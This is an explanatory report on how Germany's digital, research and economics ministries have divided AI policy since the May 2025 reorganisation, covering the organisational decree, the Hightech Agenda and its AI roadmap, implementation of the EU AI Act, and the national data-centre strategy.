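# How Germany's digital ministry and research ministry divide AI policy

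## How the May 2025 reorganisation divided AI between the two ministries

Two German federal ministries have shared responsibility for most of the country's artificial intelligence (AI) policy since May 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) that month. Led by Karsten Wildberger, it handles AI regulation, digital infrastructure and the use of AI in public offices. The Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), led by Dorothee Bär, funds AI research and runs the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the federal programme for six key technologies. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWE), led by Katherina Reiche, lost much of its digital work in the reorganisation but still supports start-ups and has a part in data-centre policy.

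In Germany, it matters a good deal which ministry is responsible for a task. Under the constitution, the chancellor sets general policy guidelines, and each minister runs a department independently within them. No minister can give orders to another. When a matter affects several departments, one ministry has lead responsibility (*Federführung*). It writes the draft and manages its progress, but must get the other ministries concerned to agree before the cabinet decides. Even a ministry with only a small stake in a bill can therefore delay it.

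BMDS, for example, has the lead for the German statute on privacy in electronic communications. The federal government explained in *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a reply to parliamentary questions from the Greens, that BMDS joins all legislative talks on confidential private communication and brings about agreement among the ministries. Lead responsibility also covers routine business. When the Left party asked which AI systems federal bodies were using, BMDS sent the government's answer (Bundesregierung, 2025) on behalf of every department.

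Before May 2025, no single ministry was responsible for AI. The education and research ministry (BMBF) funded AI research. The economics ministry handled the digital economy, data law and the development of digital technologies, while the transport ministry handled digital infrastructure and part of data policy. The interior ministry ran most of the state's information technology (IT). The justice ministry led implementation of the EU's AI Act, and the Chancellery kept responsibility for fundamental questions of digital policy.

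### What the organisational decree moved

A German chancellor can create ministries and move tasks between them by organisational decree (*Organisationserlass*), without a vote in parliament. Merz signed one on 6 May 2025, his first day in office, with immediate effect. The decree, published in the federal law gazette as *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), has eighteen clauses, many of them on unrelated matters such as sport and consumer protection. AI appears by name only once, in the term "EU-AI-Acts". The two ministries' other AI responsibilities follow from broader terms such as "digital policy", or from Merz leaving existing tasks where they were.

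Clause I created BMDS, and clause II renamed BMBF as BMFTR. Clause XII then lists what BMDS received, ministry by ministry:

- From Justice came the lead for implementing the AI Act in Germany.
- From Economic Affairs came digital policy, the law of data use, the digital economy, data availability, digital sovereignty and the annual Digital Summit.
- From Transport came digital and data policy and digital infrastructures.
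- From the Interior came digital administration, the steering of federal IT, the government's networks and cybersecurity within the federal administration.
- From Finance came most of the federal IT centre (ITZBund) and the state's "sovereign cloud".
- From the Chancellery came the fundamental questions of digital policy, together with strategic foresight.

Under clause VIII, BMFTR gave up school and vocational education, lifelong learning and related education research to the family ministry. Under clause X, it took over from the economic affairs ministry the fundamental questions of innovation and technology policy, the development of digital technologies, space, computer games, the Hightech Agenda, "Gigafactories" and SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Clause X also confirms that quantum technologies and nuclear fusion stay with BMFTR. AI research funding stayed without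 such a confirmation, because no clause moved it.

The decree transferred no tasks between BMDS and BMFTR. Their boundary on AI comes mainly from how Merz divided the old economics ministry's digital portfolio, and the decree describes the two shares in similar terms. A scheme to help German firms build AI models could count as "development of digital technologies", which belongs to BMFTR, or as "digital economy", which belongs to BMDS. The decree has no rule for such cases. Under Clause XVIII, each transfer includes the European and international side of the task, so each ministry also represents its own part in Brussels. The ministers had until 1 August 2025 to settle the remaining details among themselves and report them to the head of the Chancellery.

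Staff transfers followed the same pattern. By May 2026, according to the Bundesregierung, about 546 posts had moved to BMDS: roughly 290 from the Interior Ministry, 129 from Transport, 48 from Economic Affairs, 41 from Finance, 29 from Justice and 10 from the Chancellery. None came from BMFTR. More than half of the posts came from the ministry that had run the state's own IT, and only a small share came from the ministries that had handled AI and the digital economy.

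### Units and tasks inside the ministries

BMDS's first draft organisation chart, dated 18 June 2025, listed units but no staff names. It placed AI in the department for digital policy and economy (DW), in a sub-department for "economy, data and AI". Two of the sub-department's units had AI in their titles, "AI and data economy" (DW II 2) and "Artificial intelligence" (DW II 3). It also had units for data, for computing infrastructure and applications (DW II 5), and for start-ups.

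Six weeks later, in the draft of 1 August, BMDS had only one AI unit left (DW II 2). DW II 3 had become the unit for data law and the data economy, the start-up unit was gone, and the computing unit kept its number and title. All three remaining units appear unchanged, with the same heads, in the BMDS (2026) chart dated 1 May, so this part of the ministry settled early. The computing unit is next to the AI unit and outside the department for digital infrastructures, which handles broadband, mobile networks and radio frequencies.

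The charts also show an overlap that the decree's wording allowed. Both 2025 drafts included a BMDS unit for "digital technologies", although Merz had given the development of digital technologies to BMFTR. By May 2026 that unit was gone, but another was called "national digital policy; promotion of digital technologies". BMDS therefore still has a role in promoting technologies that BMFTR is responsible for developing.

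A separate unit in BMDS handles AI in the federal administration. It belongs to the department for the Deutschland-Stack, a planned set of shared software components for federal, state and local authorities. The unit was first called "AI in the federal administration, coordination of data labs" and is now called "KI Bund, Chief AI Officer". The post of unit head was vacant in August 2025 and had been filled by May 2026.

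A staff unit for the Hightech Agenda publishes BMFTR's AI plans, according to the imprint of the ministry's leaflet *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Chancellery, which follows the work of all ministries, also divides responsibility for AI. Its department for digital affairs and state modernisation is separate from the units for AI and digital infrastructure (423) and for research (424), according to its chart (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026).

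The AI roadmap of May 2026, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is the fullest guide to who does what. It lists ministries as "implementation partners" for nearly every milestone but designates no lead. However, the names are not in alphabetical order, and the ministry listed first is usually the one the decree's wording also points to. The table draws on both documents, but only its first row is based on an explicit grant of the lead. The other rows are inferences of varying strength.

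| Task | Lead ministry | Other ministries and bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing the EU's AI Act | BMDS | Federal Network Agency and existing supervisory authorities |
| AI research funding | BMFTR | BMWE, federal states |
| Supercomputers for research | BMFTR | Federal states |
| Data centres | BMDS | BMFTR, BMWE, federal states, EU |
| AI in public administration | BMDS | Labour and agriculture ministries |
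| Support for AI start-ups | BMWE | BMFTR, BMDS, environment ministry, federal states |

Support for companies is the most divided of these tasks, and a founder looking for federal help may have to deal with three or four ministries. BMWE is listed first for the goal of quadrupling the number of AI start-ups to 4,000 by 2030, which is consistent with the start-up unit no longer appearing on the BMDS chart. For getting small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI, the labour ministry is listed first and BMWE second, and BMDS is absent. BMFTR is listed first for industrial AI and robotics. SPRIND, which moved to BMFTR in 2025, is to help build at least three European laboratories for the most advanced models.

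The roadmap also lists BMFTR first for test centres and regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI applications under supervision. BMDS is listed second, although sandboxes are provided for in the AI Act, on which BMDS has the lead. The roadmap again lists BMFTR before BMDS for the planned AI gigafactory, a very large data centre with EU backing.

The clearest BMDS task is the law that implements the AI Act, which has been in force since 29 July 2026. The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets duties for those who develop, supply or use AI systems, and member states had to designate their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains in *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Germany missed that deadline. BMDS's draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), came out that September, and the cabinet adopted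 the bill on 11 February 2026. Wildberger (2026) rejected the idea of a new AI "super-authority" when he presented the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*. Companies were to keep their existing market supervisors, and the Federal Network Agency, until then mainly a regulator of telecommunications and energy, would coordinate those supervisors, run a sandbox and take complaints. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 10 July, according to the chronology in Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). Business associations welcomed the legal certainty, while the opposition and civil-society groups criticised gaps in the protection of fundamental rights and a confused division of responsibilities, as heise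 online reported in *Bundestag passes AI law*. An amendment in the committee papers of the Deutscher Bundestag requires the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028.

### Early judgements and the power to coordinate

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, published *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung* (2025) in April 2025, before the decree. In it, Bitkom asked for a ministry with responsibility for the core digital subjects, rights to coordinate other ministries, a *Digitalvorbehalt* (a right of reservation on digital matters) and an adequate budget. Bitkom responded warmly to the decree on 7 May. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst (2025), counted AI among the important subjects that BMDS had received and particularly praised the ministry's new say over IT spending. He said that a real "digital check" of relevant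 legislation and a strong budget with responsibility for investment were still missing. He also wanted BMDS to have an advisory voice on identity management, which stayed with the interior ministry.

heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026* reports that €2.3 billion of the total is for broadband and nearly €1 billion is for IT infrastructure. Those two items take up almost three quarters of the budget, so BMDS has far less money for its own AI policy than the total suggests.

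The Greens, in opposition, had wanted a digital ministry. In the questions that led to the Bundesregierung's *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025), they called the scattering of responsibilities a central obstacle to digital policy. Under earlier governments, they argued, ministries had failed to coordinate and had paid for IT systems that did not connect. They also said that when ministries shared the lead on important EU digital laws, Germany had repeatedly abstained because the ministries could not agree on a position. The Greens asked which tasks would stay outside BMDS and how it would coordinate them. The government replied on 24 July 2025 that BMDS was still negotiating with the ministries that had to give up tasks, and that it could not yet say how many units or posts would move, or when.

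A year after the decree, the Greens concluded that BMDS had not become the strategic driver they had hoped for. They pointed to months of negotiation over the transfers and noted that the ministry had run its own IT system only since the end of March 2026. One of their questions was about difficulties in dividing responsibilities between BMDS and other ministries. The federal government answered that BMDS had faced the challenges expected of a new ministry and had overcome them. It gave no example of a dispute over responsibilities. On 30 April 2026, BMDS had 109 unfilled posts, 13 of them in the department that deals with AI.

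BMDS's strongest power over other ministries is its right to approve their IT spending (*Zustimmungsvorbehalt*), set out in clause XIII. Previously, only the finance ministry had held such a veto, as heise online noted in *Approval Requirement*. A project needs BMDS's consent if it costs at least €500,000 a year or €3 million over its lifetime, or if it serves a strategic purpose. Defence, the intelligence service, police and security tasks, and the tax administration are exempt. By the end of March 2026, BMDS had reviewed more than 200 projects, attached comments or conditions to over 50 and rejected a few. In April, the number awaiting review rose tenfold as ministries prepared their 2027 budgets. AI was one of the review's priorities for those budgets.

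The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) reported in *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026) that BMDS had been unable to check all the projects by the budget round's deadlines. There were also no rules for tracking whether ministries followed its conditions or for dealing with those that didn't. BMDS replied that it had never planned to check everything by then and could impose conditions later. The auditors doubted that conditions would be permissible or effective once ministries had drawn up their budgets. This evidence suggests that BMDS's formal veto is currently hard to enforce.

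BMDS also chairs the committee of state secretaries, the top officials below the ministers, that steers the government's programme for modernising the administration. Like the approval right, this role concerns how the state itself works. The government defines the spending under review as money for IT infrastructure, operations, hardware, software and related services in the direct federal administration. That would include a new computer system for BMFTR's own offices but not a BMFTR grant to a university for AI research. The decree also gives BMDS no general right to stop another ministry's bill or funding programme on AI. BMDS can press its view on a planned BMFTR programme only as one of the ministries whose agreement BMFTR needs.

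## The Hightech Agenda and its AI offensive since July 2025

The Hightech Agenda sets goals and funding measures for six key technologies: AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. Research minister Dorothee Bär told the Bundestag that her ministry had written the agenda and the whole government had then adopted it (Bär, 2025, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, Dorothee Bär, zur Hightech-Agenda*). The agenda therefore covers work in ministries that Bär cannot instruct.

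### From BMFTR's draft to the cabinet decision

BMFTR's draft for the other ministries, *Hightech_Agenda_Deutschland* (2025), is dated 7 July 2025. The cabinet adopted the agenda on 30 July, so the other ministries had little more than three weeks to review it. The final version, *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* (Bundesministerium für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, 2025), kept the draft's three AI goals and main target but increased the number of AI measures from 11 to 16.

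The five additions were:

- German participation in a planned European project on industrial AI
- support for AI companies founded by scientists, through the start-up programme EXIST and a new initiative called AI Nation
- possible participation in a European project on edge computing, which processes data close to where it arises
- a preference for open standards, free training data and open-source software
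- programmes on AI for the common good and for democracy

Several changes match the interests of other ministries. BMWE is responsible for start-ups and BMDS for digital sovereignty, the reason for preferring open software. The draft promised science, research and business better access to computers, data and AI software, and the final text added public administration, also a BMDS responsibility. A new passage on employers and unions jointly shaping the use of AI matches the labour ministry's interests. Neither version records who requested which change, so these attributions are inferences.

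Some commitments became firmer between the draft and the final text, and others became weaker. The draft only promised to look at easier ways for the state to buy from start-ups, while the final text promised to let public bodies order directly from start-ups up to a special limit of €100,000. The final text dropped the draft's start date of early 2026 for linking Germany's leading AI research centres. Its introduction also added that all measures depend on available funds.

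The review did not settle who would carry out the AI measures, as neither version assigns any of them to a ministry. In the Bundestag, the research committee leads on the agenda. The digital committee is one of four that are only consulted, according to *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

### The 10% target and the flagship measures

The AI offensive is the first of the agenda's three AI goals. By 2030, 10% of Germany's economic output is to be "AI-based", labour productivity is to rise and AI is to become an important tool in research and industry. The agenda does not define "AI-based". In *Hightech Agenda der Bundesregierung*, a set of parliamentary questions from December 2025, the Left party asked for the definition, the current share, the evidence that 10% was achievable and how it would be measured (Lemke, Gohlke and colleagues, 2025).

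How the 10% is defined makes a large difference. Germany's annual output is a little over €4 trillion, so 10% is more than €400 billion. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland's AI roadmap, published in May 2026, cites two estimates of AI's economic potential in Germany. Statista, a data company, expects an AI market of €53 billion in 2032, or a little over 1% of current output. The consultancy IW Consult puts the potential at €440 billion of value added in 2034, including €330 billion from higher productivity in firms that use AI.

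The target is therefore plausible only if it includes the gains of AI users as well as the sales of AI suppliers, and those gains are hard to measure. A statistician would have to estimate how much a car manufacturer, for example, would have produced without AI, or count the whole output of every firm that uses it. The second method would make the target easy to reach, but it would be a poor measure of AI's contribution. The roadmap has eight milestones for this goal, with indicators such as the number of start-ups and the share of smaller manufacturers using AI, but none of them measures the 10%.

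The agenda calls its main measures "flagships". The table below shows the most important ones, apart from those for computing centres. The agenda names no ministry for these flagships, so the last column is based on the partners listed in the roadmap for the related milestones.

| Flagship measure | Start planned in the agenda | Ministry the roadmap points to |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics booster: multi-purpose robots, test and training centres | 2026 | BMFTR |
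| AI projects with key industries such as cars and chemicals | First projects from 2026 | BMFTR, with the labour ministry for smaller firms |
| AI companies founded by scientists | No date | BMWE |
| Second stage of the AI service centres | 2025 | BMFTR |
| Funding for next-generation AI models | 2025 | BMFTR |
| Network of leading AI research centres | No date | BMFTR |
| Research programme on software engineering | 2027 | BMFTR |

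BMDS does not come first for any of these measures. Its part in the agenda is mainly in computing capacity, data and public administration.

### The money

The government has announced at least €18 billion for the whole Hightech Agenda by 2029. According to Lemke and colleagues, about €5.5 billion of this is to come from the special fund, the debt-financed federal fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, and nearly €4.5 billion from the climate and transformation fund, a separate federal fund for climate policy and the modernisation of industry. The core budget is to supply the remaining €8 billion, at about €2 billion a year over four years. The SPD-Fraktion, the parliamentary group of Merz's coalition partner, also puts the total at about €18 billion.

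This breakdown by funding source does not show how much is for AI. *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government's response to its expert commission on research and innovation, gives a separate figure for fusion of more than €2 billion in this legislative period. The nearest comparable figure for AI is older and covers money already committed to AI measures across all ministries, which the government put at about 0.18% of the 2024 federal budget, or somewhat less than €900 million.

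More than half of the €18 billion comes from outside the core budget, and parliament has already intervened in one of the two funds. During the talks on the 2026 budget, it blocked the whole €1 billion that BMFTR was due to manage from the special fund that year, most of which was for the Hightech Agenda. The budget committee wanted detailed plans for each item before releasing the money. Lemke and colleagues also pointed out that €2.52 billion in the special fund had moved from microelectronics, another of the six key technologies, to road building.

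The agenda makes its measures conditional on available budget funds and on whether the constitution allows the federal government to pay for them. The second condition matters for AI because universities are mainly the responsibility of the federal states. The roadmap repeats both conditions for all federal measures, so a ministry listed as a partner for a milestone has not promised any money for it.

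### What the AI roadmap commits the ministries to

The detailed planning for the agenda was left to six technology roadmaps, which BMFTR and other parts of the government prepared in meetings with research institutes, companies and associations. Participants in the first general meeting on AI, on 23 January 2026, included Aleph Alpha, DeepL, SAP, Siemens and two trade unions, according to *Beteiligungsformate zur Hightech Agenda* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Most participants in the second, on 2 March, were research institutes. SPRIND, BMFTR's innovation agency, also took part.

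The resulting AI roadmap has 25 milestones. It also adds a fourth goal, on AI in health care, to the agenda's original three. The most important milestones outside computing are:

| Date | Milestone | Federal partners, in the roadmap's order |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Access to a capable AI base model in Germany | BMFTR, BMWE |
| 2028 | At least three European frontier AI labs | SPRIND |
| 2028 | At least 100 examples of AI research put into practice | BMFTR, agriculture ministry, environment ministry, BMWE |
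| 2028 | AI-supported documentation in more than 70% of health and care institutions | Health ministry and its agencies |
| 2029 | AI in the core processes of more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers | Labour ministry, BMWE, BMFTR |
| 2029 | At least three AI systems for specific fields | BMFTR, BMWE |
| 2030 | 4,000 AI start-ups, four times the 2025 number | BMWE, BMFTR, BMDS, environment ministry |
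| 2030 | Public administration as an anchor customer for German and European AI | BMDS, labour ministry, agriculture ministry |
| 2030 | A leading AI model, system or tool developed with German participation | BMFTR, SPRIND |

BMFTR is a partner in 15 of the 25 milestones, BMWE in 10 and BMDS in 8. All three are partners in 5. BMFTR is listed first in 12 milestones, BMDS in 2 and BMWE in 1. BMFTR's area of responsibility covers 18 of the 25 if SPRIND's milestones are included. The agriculture ministry is a partner in 7, one fewer than BMDS.

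The work of BMDS and BMFTR overlaps closely, with seven of BMDS's eight milestones also listing BMFTR. The exception is the milestone on public administration, the area in which BMDS has its strongest powers. BMDS is absent from all four milestones on developing new AI models, even though it is responsible for the AI Act, which regulates such models. These counts of names do not measure money, staff or influence.

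The milestone on AI capacity and skills shows what sharing means in practice. By 2030, citizens, researchers, students and companies are to be able to try out AI and find suitable training and advice. The roadmap lists BMFTR, BMDS, BMWE, the labour ministry, the agriculture ministry and the federal states. Four of these ministries already support advice centres or networks for companies:

- BMFTR funds the AI service centres.
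- BMWE funds the Mittelstand-Digital centres, which advise small and medium-sized firms free of charge.
- BMWE and BMDS jointly run a network of digital hubs, including AI hubs in Karlsruhe and Saarbrücken.
- The labour ministry has its own "future centres", which help firms introduce AI together with their employees.

The roadmap plans to connect these services more closely, but it does not merge them or put one ministry in charge. BMWE is reorganising its own part. Its network had 22 centres in early 2026 and was due to end at the close of the year, with a smaller one to follow in 2027, according to the Bundesregierung's response to the expert commission. BMFTR is listed first for the shared milestone, but it cannot decide how many centres BMWE keeps. Because the milestone is shared and sets no target for either of its indicators, the number of AI services and the share of people using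 them, it would be hard to show that any one ministry had failed to do its part.

The milestone on public administration has a similar weakness. It is meant to make the state an anchor customer, which commits to buying early so that suppliers can count on the revenue. The roadmap would measure this by the number of public services that use AI and the number of offers on an online marketplace, but an authority could improve both figures by using American models.

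### Who pays for language models and frontier labs

OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open-source language models for all official EU languages, began in February 2025. The European Commission finances it with €20.65 million from its Digital Europe Programme. The German members are the University of Tübingen, the Jülich research centre, the Fraunhofer Society and the companies Aleph Alpha and ellamind. The German federal government has no direct financial share, according to *Zum Vorhaben eines quelloffenen europäischen Sprachmodells* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its reply to questions from the AfD party. The project trains its models on JUPITER in Jülich and other supercomputers of EuroHPC, the joint undertaking of the EU and its member states. According to the project, it has guaranteed access to more than ten million hours of processor time.

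Soofi, a German project to build an open-source base model, receives its federal funding of about €20 million from BMWE. A base model is a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt for their own uses. The decree made BMFTR responsible for developing digital technologies, but BMWE still funds work in this field. The roadmap lists both ministries for the 2027 milestone on a base model.

BMDS is involved as a user of language models. Federal administration staff can work with different models through an AI portal called KIPITZ, and the administration can quickly replace one model with another. KIPITZ already offers EuroLLM-9B, which the government describes as a model from the OpenEuroLLM project. BMFTR nevertheless sent the reply to the AfD on behalf of the whole government, including the part about the administration's software. The government also said it had made no decisions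 on funding AI models beyond what the Hightech Agenda provides for.

The roadmap's wording on models is cautious. The 2027 milestone is "access" to a capable base model, which Germany could get without training a new one. Germany could meet the 2030 milestone with a leading model, system or tool, developed in Germany or elsewhere in Europe with German participation. The indicators for 2030 include model size and benchmark results, but the roadmap sets no target value for either.

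Under the plan for frontier AI labs, the European laboratories for the most advanced models, at least three are to be building their own models and running products on a large scale by 2028. SPRIND is to support them through a competition for new model designs and training methods, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Success depends partly on how much private capital the labs raise. Responsibility for this milestone is clearer than for most of the others because SPRIND is the only federal partner.

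### Criticism and results so far

Before the cabinet adopted the agenda, Bitkom's *Wegweiser für die Hightech-Republik* (2025) blamed overly complex funding, fragmented responsibilities and poorly digitised administration for holding back new technology in Germany. The agenda partly addressed the complexity of funding by concentrating on six technologies, but it left responsibilities largely as fragmented as before. A later Bundestag paper on AI still called for faster funding procedures and coordination across ministries.

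The expert commission on research and innovation, an independent advisory body, had repeatedly urged the government to focus on priorities and set measurable criteria for success. In its response of February 2026, the government presented the agenda as a "radical new start" that did both. The first chapter of the commission's next report, published by the Bundestag, covers how the government is carrying out the agenda.

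The AI roadmap partly meets the commission's demand for measurable criteria. Each of its 25 milestones has a date and at least one indicator, but only seven have an explicit numerical target. The indicator for test centres, for example, is the number of centres, with no target figure. The roadmap describes its indicators as first examples, so later versions may be stricter.

The Left party criticised the government over openness as well as money. When the party asked who would help prepare the roadmaps, the government first referred only to "relevant" participants from business, science, the federal states and the EU. The party complained, but the government gave no more details. In April 2026, the government published the names of the institutions but withheld those of individuals, citing their personal rights. The lists for the two general AI meetings included no digital-rights or consumer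 organisations.

The Greens also brought up the months spent on the reorganisation in their questions about Bär's first year in office, which the government answered in *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

AI produced visible results more slowly than some of the other technologies. In November 2025, Bär counted Europe's fastest supercomputer among the first flagships, but acknowledged that some of the projects had begun under earlier governments. The government's February 2026 list of flagships already under way included quantum computing, microelectronics, biotechnology, gene therapy and fusion, but not AI, although the government had promised in the agenda to start funding new AI models and expand the AI service centres in 2025. The list was not complete, so work on both may have begun. In May 2026,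 the robotics funding and the projects with key industries were still listed as planned in the roadmap.

Only one of the 25 milestones, making it easier to use health data for developing AI, was due in 2026. It depends on two laws prepared by the health ministry. The cabinet adopted one of them, on medical registries, on 11 March 2026, and according to the roadmap it was expected to take effect during the year. Neither BMDS nor BMFTR is a partner for this milestone. The government plans its first review of all six roadmaps for spring 2027, and BMFTR and BMWE are to make the base model available by the end of that year.

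## Data centres and public supercomputers since 2025

AI developers need large numbers of specialised processors, and in Germany the ministry responsible for them depends on the type of facility that houses them. BMFTR helps to fund supercomputers at universities and research centres because they are research facilities, while BMDS is responsible for commercial data centres because they are digital infrastructure. Both types of facility need a large, steady supply of electricity, and BMWE is responsible for power grids and energy law.

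Public supercomputers and commercial data centres can use much the same hardware. The JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich and Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich both run on chips from the American company Nvidia. The government's national data-centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), lists publicly funded research computing among Germany's strengths and the near absence of commercial AI capacity among its weaknesses.

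### BMFTR's supercomputers and AI factories

Merz opened JUPITER at the Jülich research centre in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and is the first European computer that can do a billion billion calculations per second. The machine and its first years of operation cost about €500 million. EuroHPC pays half, and BMFTR and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each.

The EU receives computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, and EuroHPC allocates that time to users across Europe. Most of the German share goes to scientists, who compete for it with project proposals. BMFTR therefore cannot simply assign the machine to German AI companies, although it helped pay for it.

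The two German AI factories are meant to open public computers to more users. EuroHPC selected HammerHAI, led by the University of Stuttgart's computing centre, in December 2024, and JAIF, at Jülich, in March 2025. Both decisions came before the reorganisation. JAIF builds on JUPITER, while HammerHAI is due to get a new supercomputer designed for AI. EuroHPC shares the cost of both with the federal government and the states involved.

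In December 2025, the Bundesregierung (2025) still described both AI factories as planned and told the Greens that researchers would be able to use their computing time. Start-ups and smaller companies can also apply to use EuroHPC's AI factories, and they pay nothing for approved innovation projects. BMFTR thus supports a service for companies, although BMDS is responsible for the digital economy in general.

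### BMDS's data-centre strategy

BMDS has a unit for computing infrastructure but no programme for building data centres. Its main instrument is the national data centre strategy. The ministry opened a consultation on the strategy on 21 August 2025, according to the German Datacenter Association's entry *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) in the parliamentary lobby register. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 18 March 2026. Wildberger presented it to the Bundestag in April and thanked BMWE, BMFTR and the environment ministry for working on it.

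The government wants to double the capacity of Germany's data centres between 2025 and 2030, and to at least quadruple the part used for AI. It measures capacity by connected power, the maximum electrical load of the computing equipment. The starting point is 2,980 megawatts (MW), of which nearly 500 MW is for AI and other high-performance computing. Germany would therefore need about 6,000 MW in 2030, including about 2,000 MW for AI.

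The Borderstep Institute, whose study supplied the baseline, already expects about 2,000 MW for AI and high-performance computing by 2030, so the AI target is less ambitious than it sounds. The government's target for all data centres clearly exceeds Borderstep's forecast of 5,000 MW. The AI baseline is also uncertain. The consultancy Deloitte counts all data centres that could in principle run AI and arrives at 1,600 MW for 2025. Quadrupling that would exceed the government's target for all data centres.

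It will also take some time to tell whether the plan is working. When the Left party asked how the government would track progress, BMDS replied in *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the government has no complete list of data centres under construction or in planning, because most are private investments. The government will report on the individual measures every year, but plans to count capacity for the first time only at the end of the legislative term, which normally runs until early 2029. BMDS defended connected power as the measure that allows the best international comparison, but it is a poor guide to how much computing users can get, because newer chips do more work with the same amount of electricity.

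Only two of the strategy's 28 measures name a responsible ministry. BMFTR is responsible for a research funding call, and BMDS for moving federal IT to cloud services. The others refer to "the federal government" or to a joint effort with states, municipalities and grid operators. For most of these, the ministry shown in the table is inferred from each ministry's usual responsibilities.

| Measure | Who has to act | Position in autumn 2026 |
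|---|---|---|
| New procedure for grid connections | BMWE and grid operators | Bill in the Bundestag |
| Rules on efficiency and waste heat | BMWE | Bill in the Bundestag |
| More trade tax for host municipalities | Finance ministry | Cabinet adopted a reform in early September |
| Preferred sites and guidance for municipalities | BMDS with states and municipalities | First progress report due in spring 2027 |
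| Review of planning and permit procedures | BMDS with states and municipalities | First progress report due in spring 2027 |
| Research on sustainable data centres | BMFTR | Funding call announced for 2026 |
| More AI capacity at university computing centres | BMFTR and states | Gradual expansion, subject to talks with the states |

BMDS is responsible for monitoring all 28 measures, but other ministries control most of the laws that investors care about. BMDS also has little money to offer. Between taking office and the end of July 2026, the federal government subsidised no private data centres. The nearest thing to a subsidy is a European project on distributed computing, for which the special fund had up to €5 million available in 2026 and the government's draft budget for 2027 has €80 million. By comparison, one German company is investing €11 billion in new data centres in Brandenburg,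 as Wildberger told the Bundestag.

Industry associations welcomed the targets but found the measures thin. Bitkom (2026) called the strategy an important signal but not a great breakthrough. The internet industry association eco complained in *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026) that the passage on the Energy Efficiency Act had become much vaguer since a January draft. The cabinet had in effect left the details to BMWE's later bill.

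### Grid connections, land and permits

The grid connection is often the longest wait for a new data centre. Data centres compete for scarce grid capacity with electrified factories, large heat pumps and, above all, battery storage. Battery developers have asked the four operators of the long-distance grid for connections totalling more than 100 gigawatts. Many applicants have no firm plans to build, but their requests can still delay those who do.

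The government first changed the connection rules at the end of 2025, so that connection requests would not block existing grid capacity for years. In the strategy, it announced a more thorough reform that would give grid operators more freedom to reserve capacity for data centres and let applicants keep a reservation only if their project makes progress. Operators can also agree on a flexible connection, in which a data centre starts with less power than requested and receives more as the grid grows. Parliament created the legal basis for this in 2025.

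BMWE was working on grid connections before the strategy existed. In talks with the industry, it developed proposals for digital applications and more transparency about free capacity, as BMDS reported in August 2025 in *Zum aktuellen und künftigen Energiebedarf einer deutschen KI-Recheninfrastruktur* (Bundesregierung, 2025). Reiche then promised that grid operators would be able to connect data centres first at especially suitable points, according to *Reiche will Rechenzentren schneller ans Netz bringen* (2026). The cabinet adopted the reform, known as the grid package, on 29 July 2026, and the Bundestag's economic committee discussed it on 7 October.

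It is doubtful that the package will shorten the wait for a grid connection. Jendrischik (2026), in *Rheinisches Revier*, reported that companies in the Rhineland's lignite-mining area wait up to 15 years and that the package sets no deadline. The government's strategy lists the same area among the places with favourable grid conditions. Both can be true, since very large data centres may connect at a higher voltage than an ordinary factory, but a favourable location does not guarantee quick access.

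States and municipalities are mainly responsible for land and building permits. The federal government wants to identify preferred sites, such as former power stations and mines, and write guidance for municipalities that have little experience with data centres. It is also examining permit procedures with operators. These steps do not oblige states to change their own rules. Bavaria, for example, plans no changes to its building code for data centres, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported in October 2026. The state's contact point for investors had received about 115 enquiries, roughly 15 of them concrete projects. According to the Bavarian economics ministry, a data centre can be ready in about six months at a good site but takes several years if the grid has to be expanded first.

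The tax reform is meant to make municipalities more willing to accept data centres. When a company has several sites, the municipalities normally divide its trade tax according to the wages paid at each one. A data centre uses land and electricity but employs few people, so the municipality hosting it receives little of the tax. In March the government promised only to examine a special rule, but by September the cabinet had adopted one. Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), published the same day, found that 66% of people surveyed would welcome a data centre where they live, although 88% thought that data centres use too much energy.

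### Electricity demand and the renewable-power rule

Data centres and smaller IT installations in Germany used about 21.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 4% of national consumption. Forecasts commissioned by the economics ministry put demand at 31 TWh in 2030, about 42 TWh in 2035 and 80 TWh in 2045. A draft plan for the electricity grid has higher figures, from 78 to 116 TWh for 2037 and 2045, because it relies on the connections large customers say they will need.

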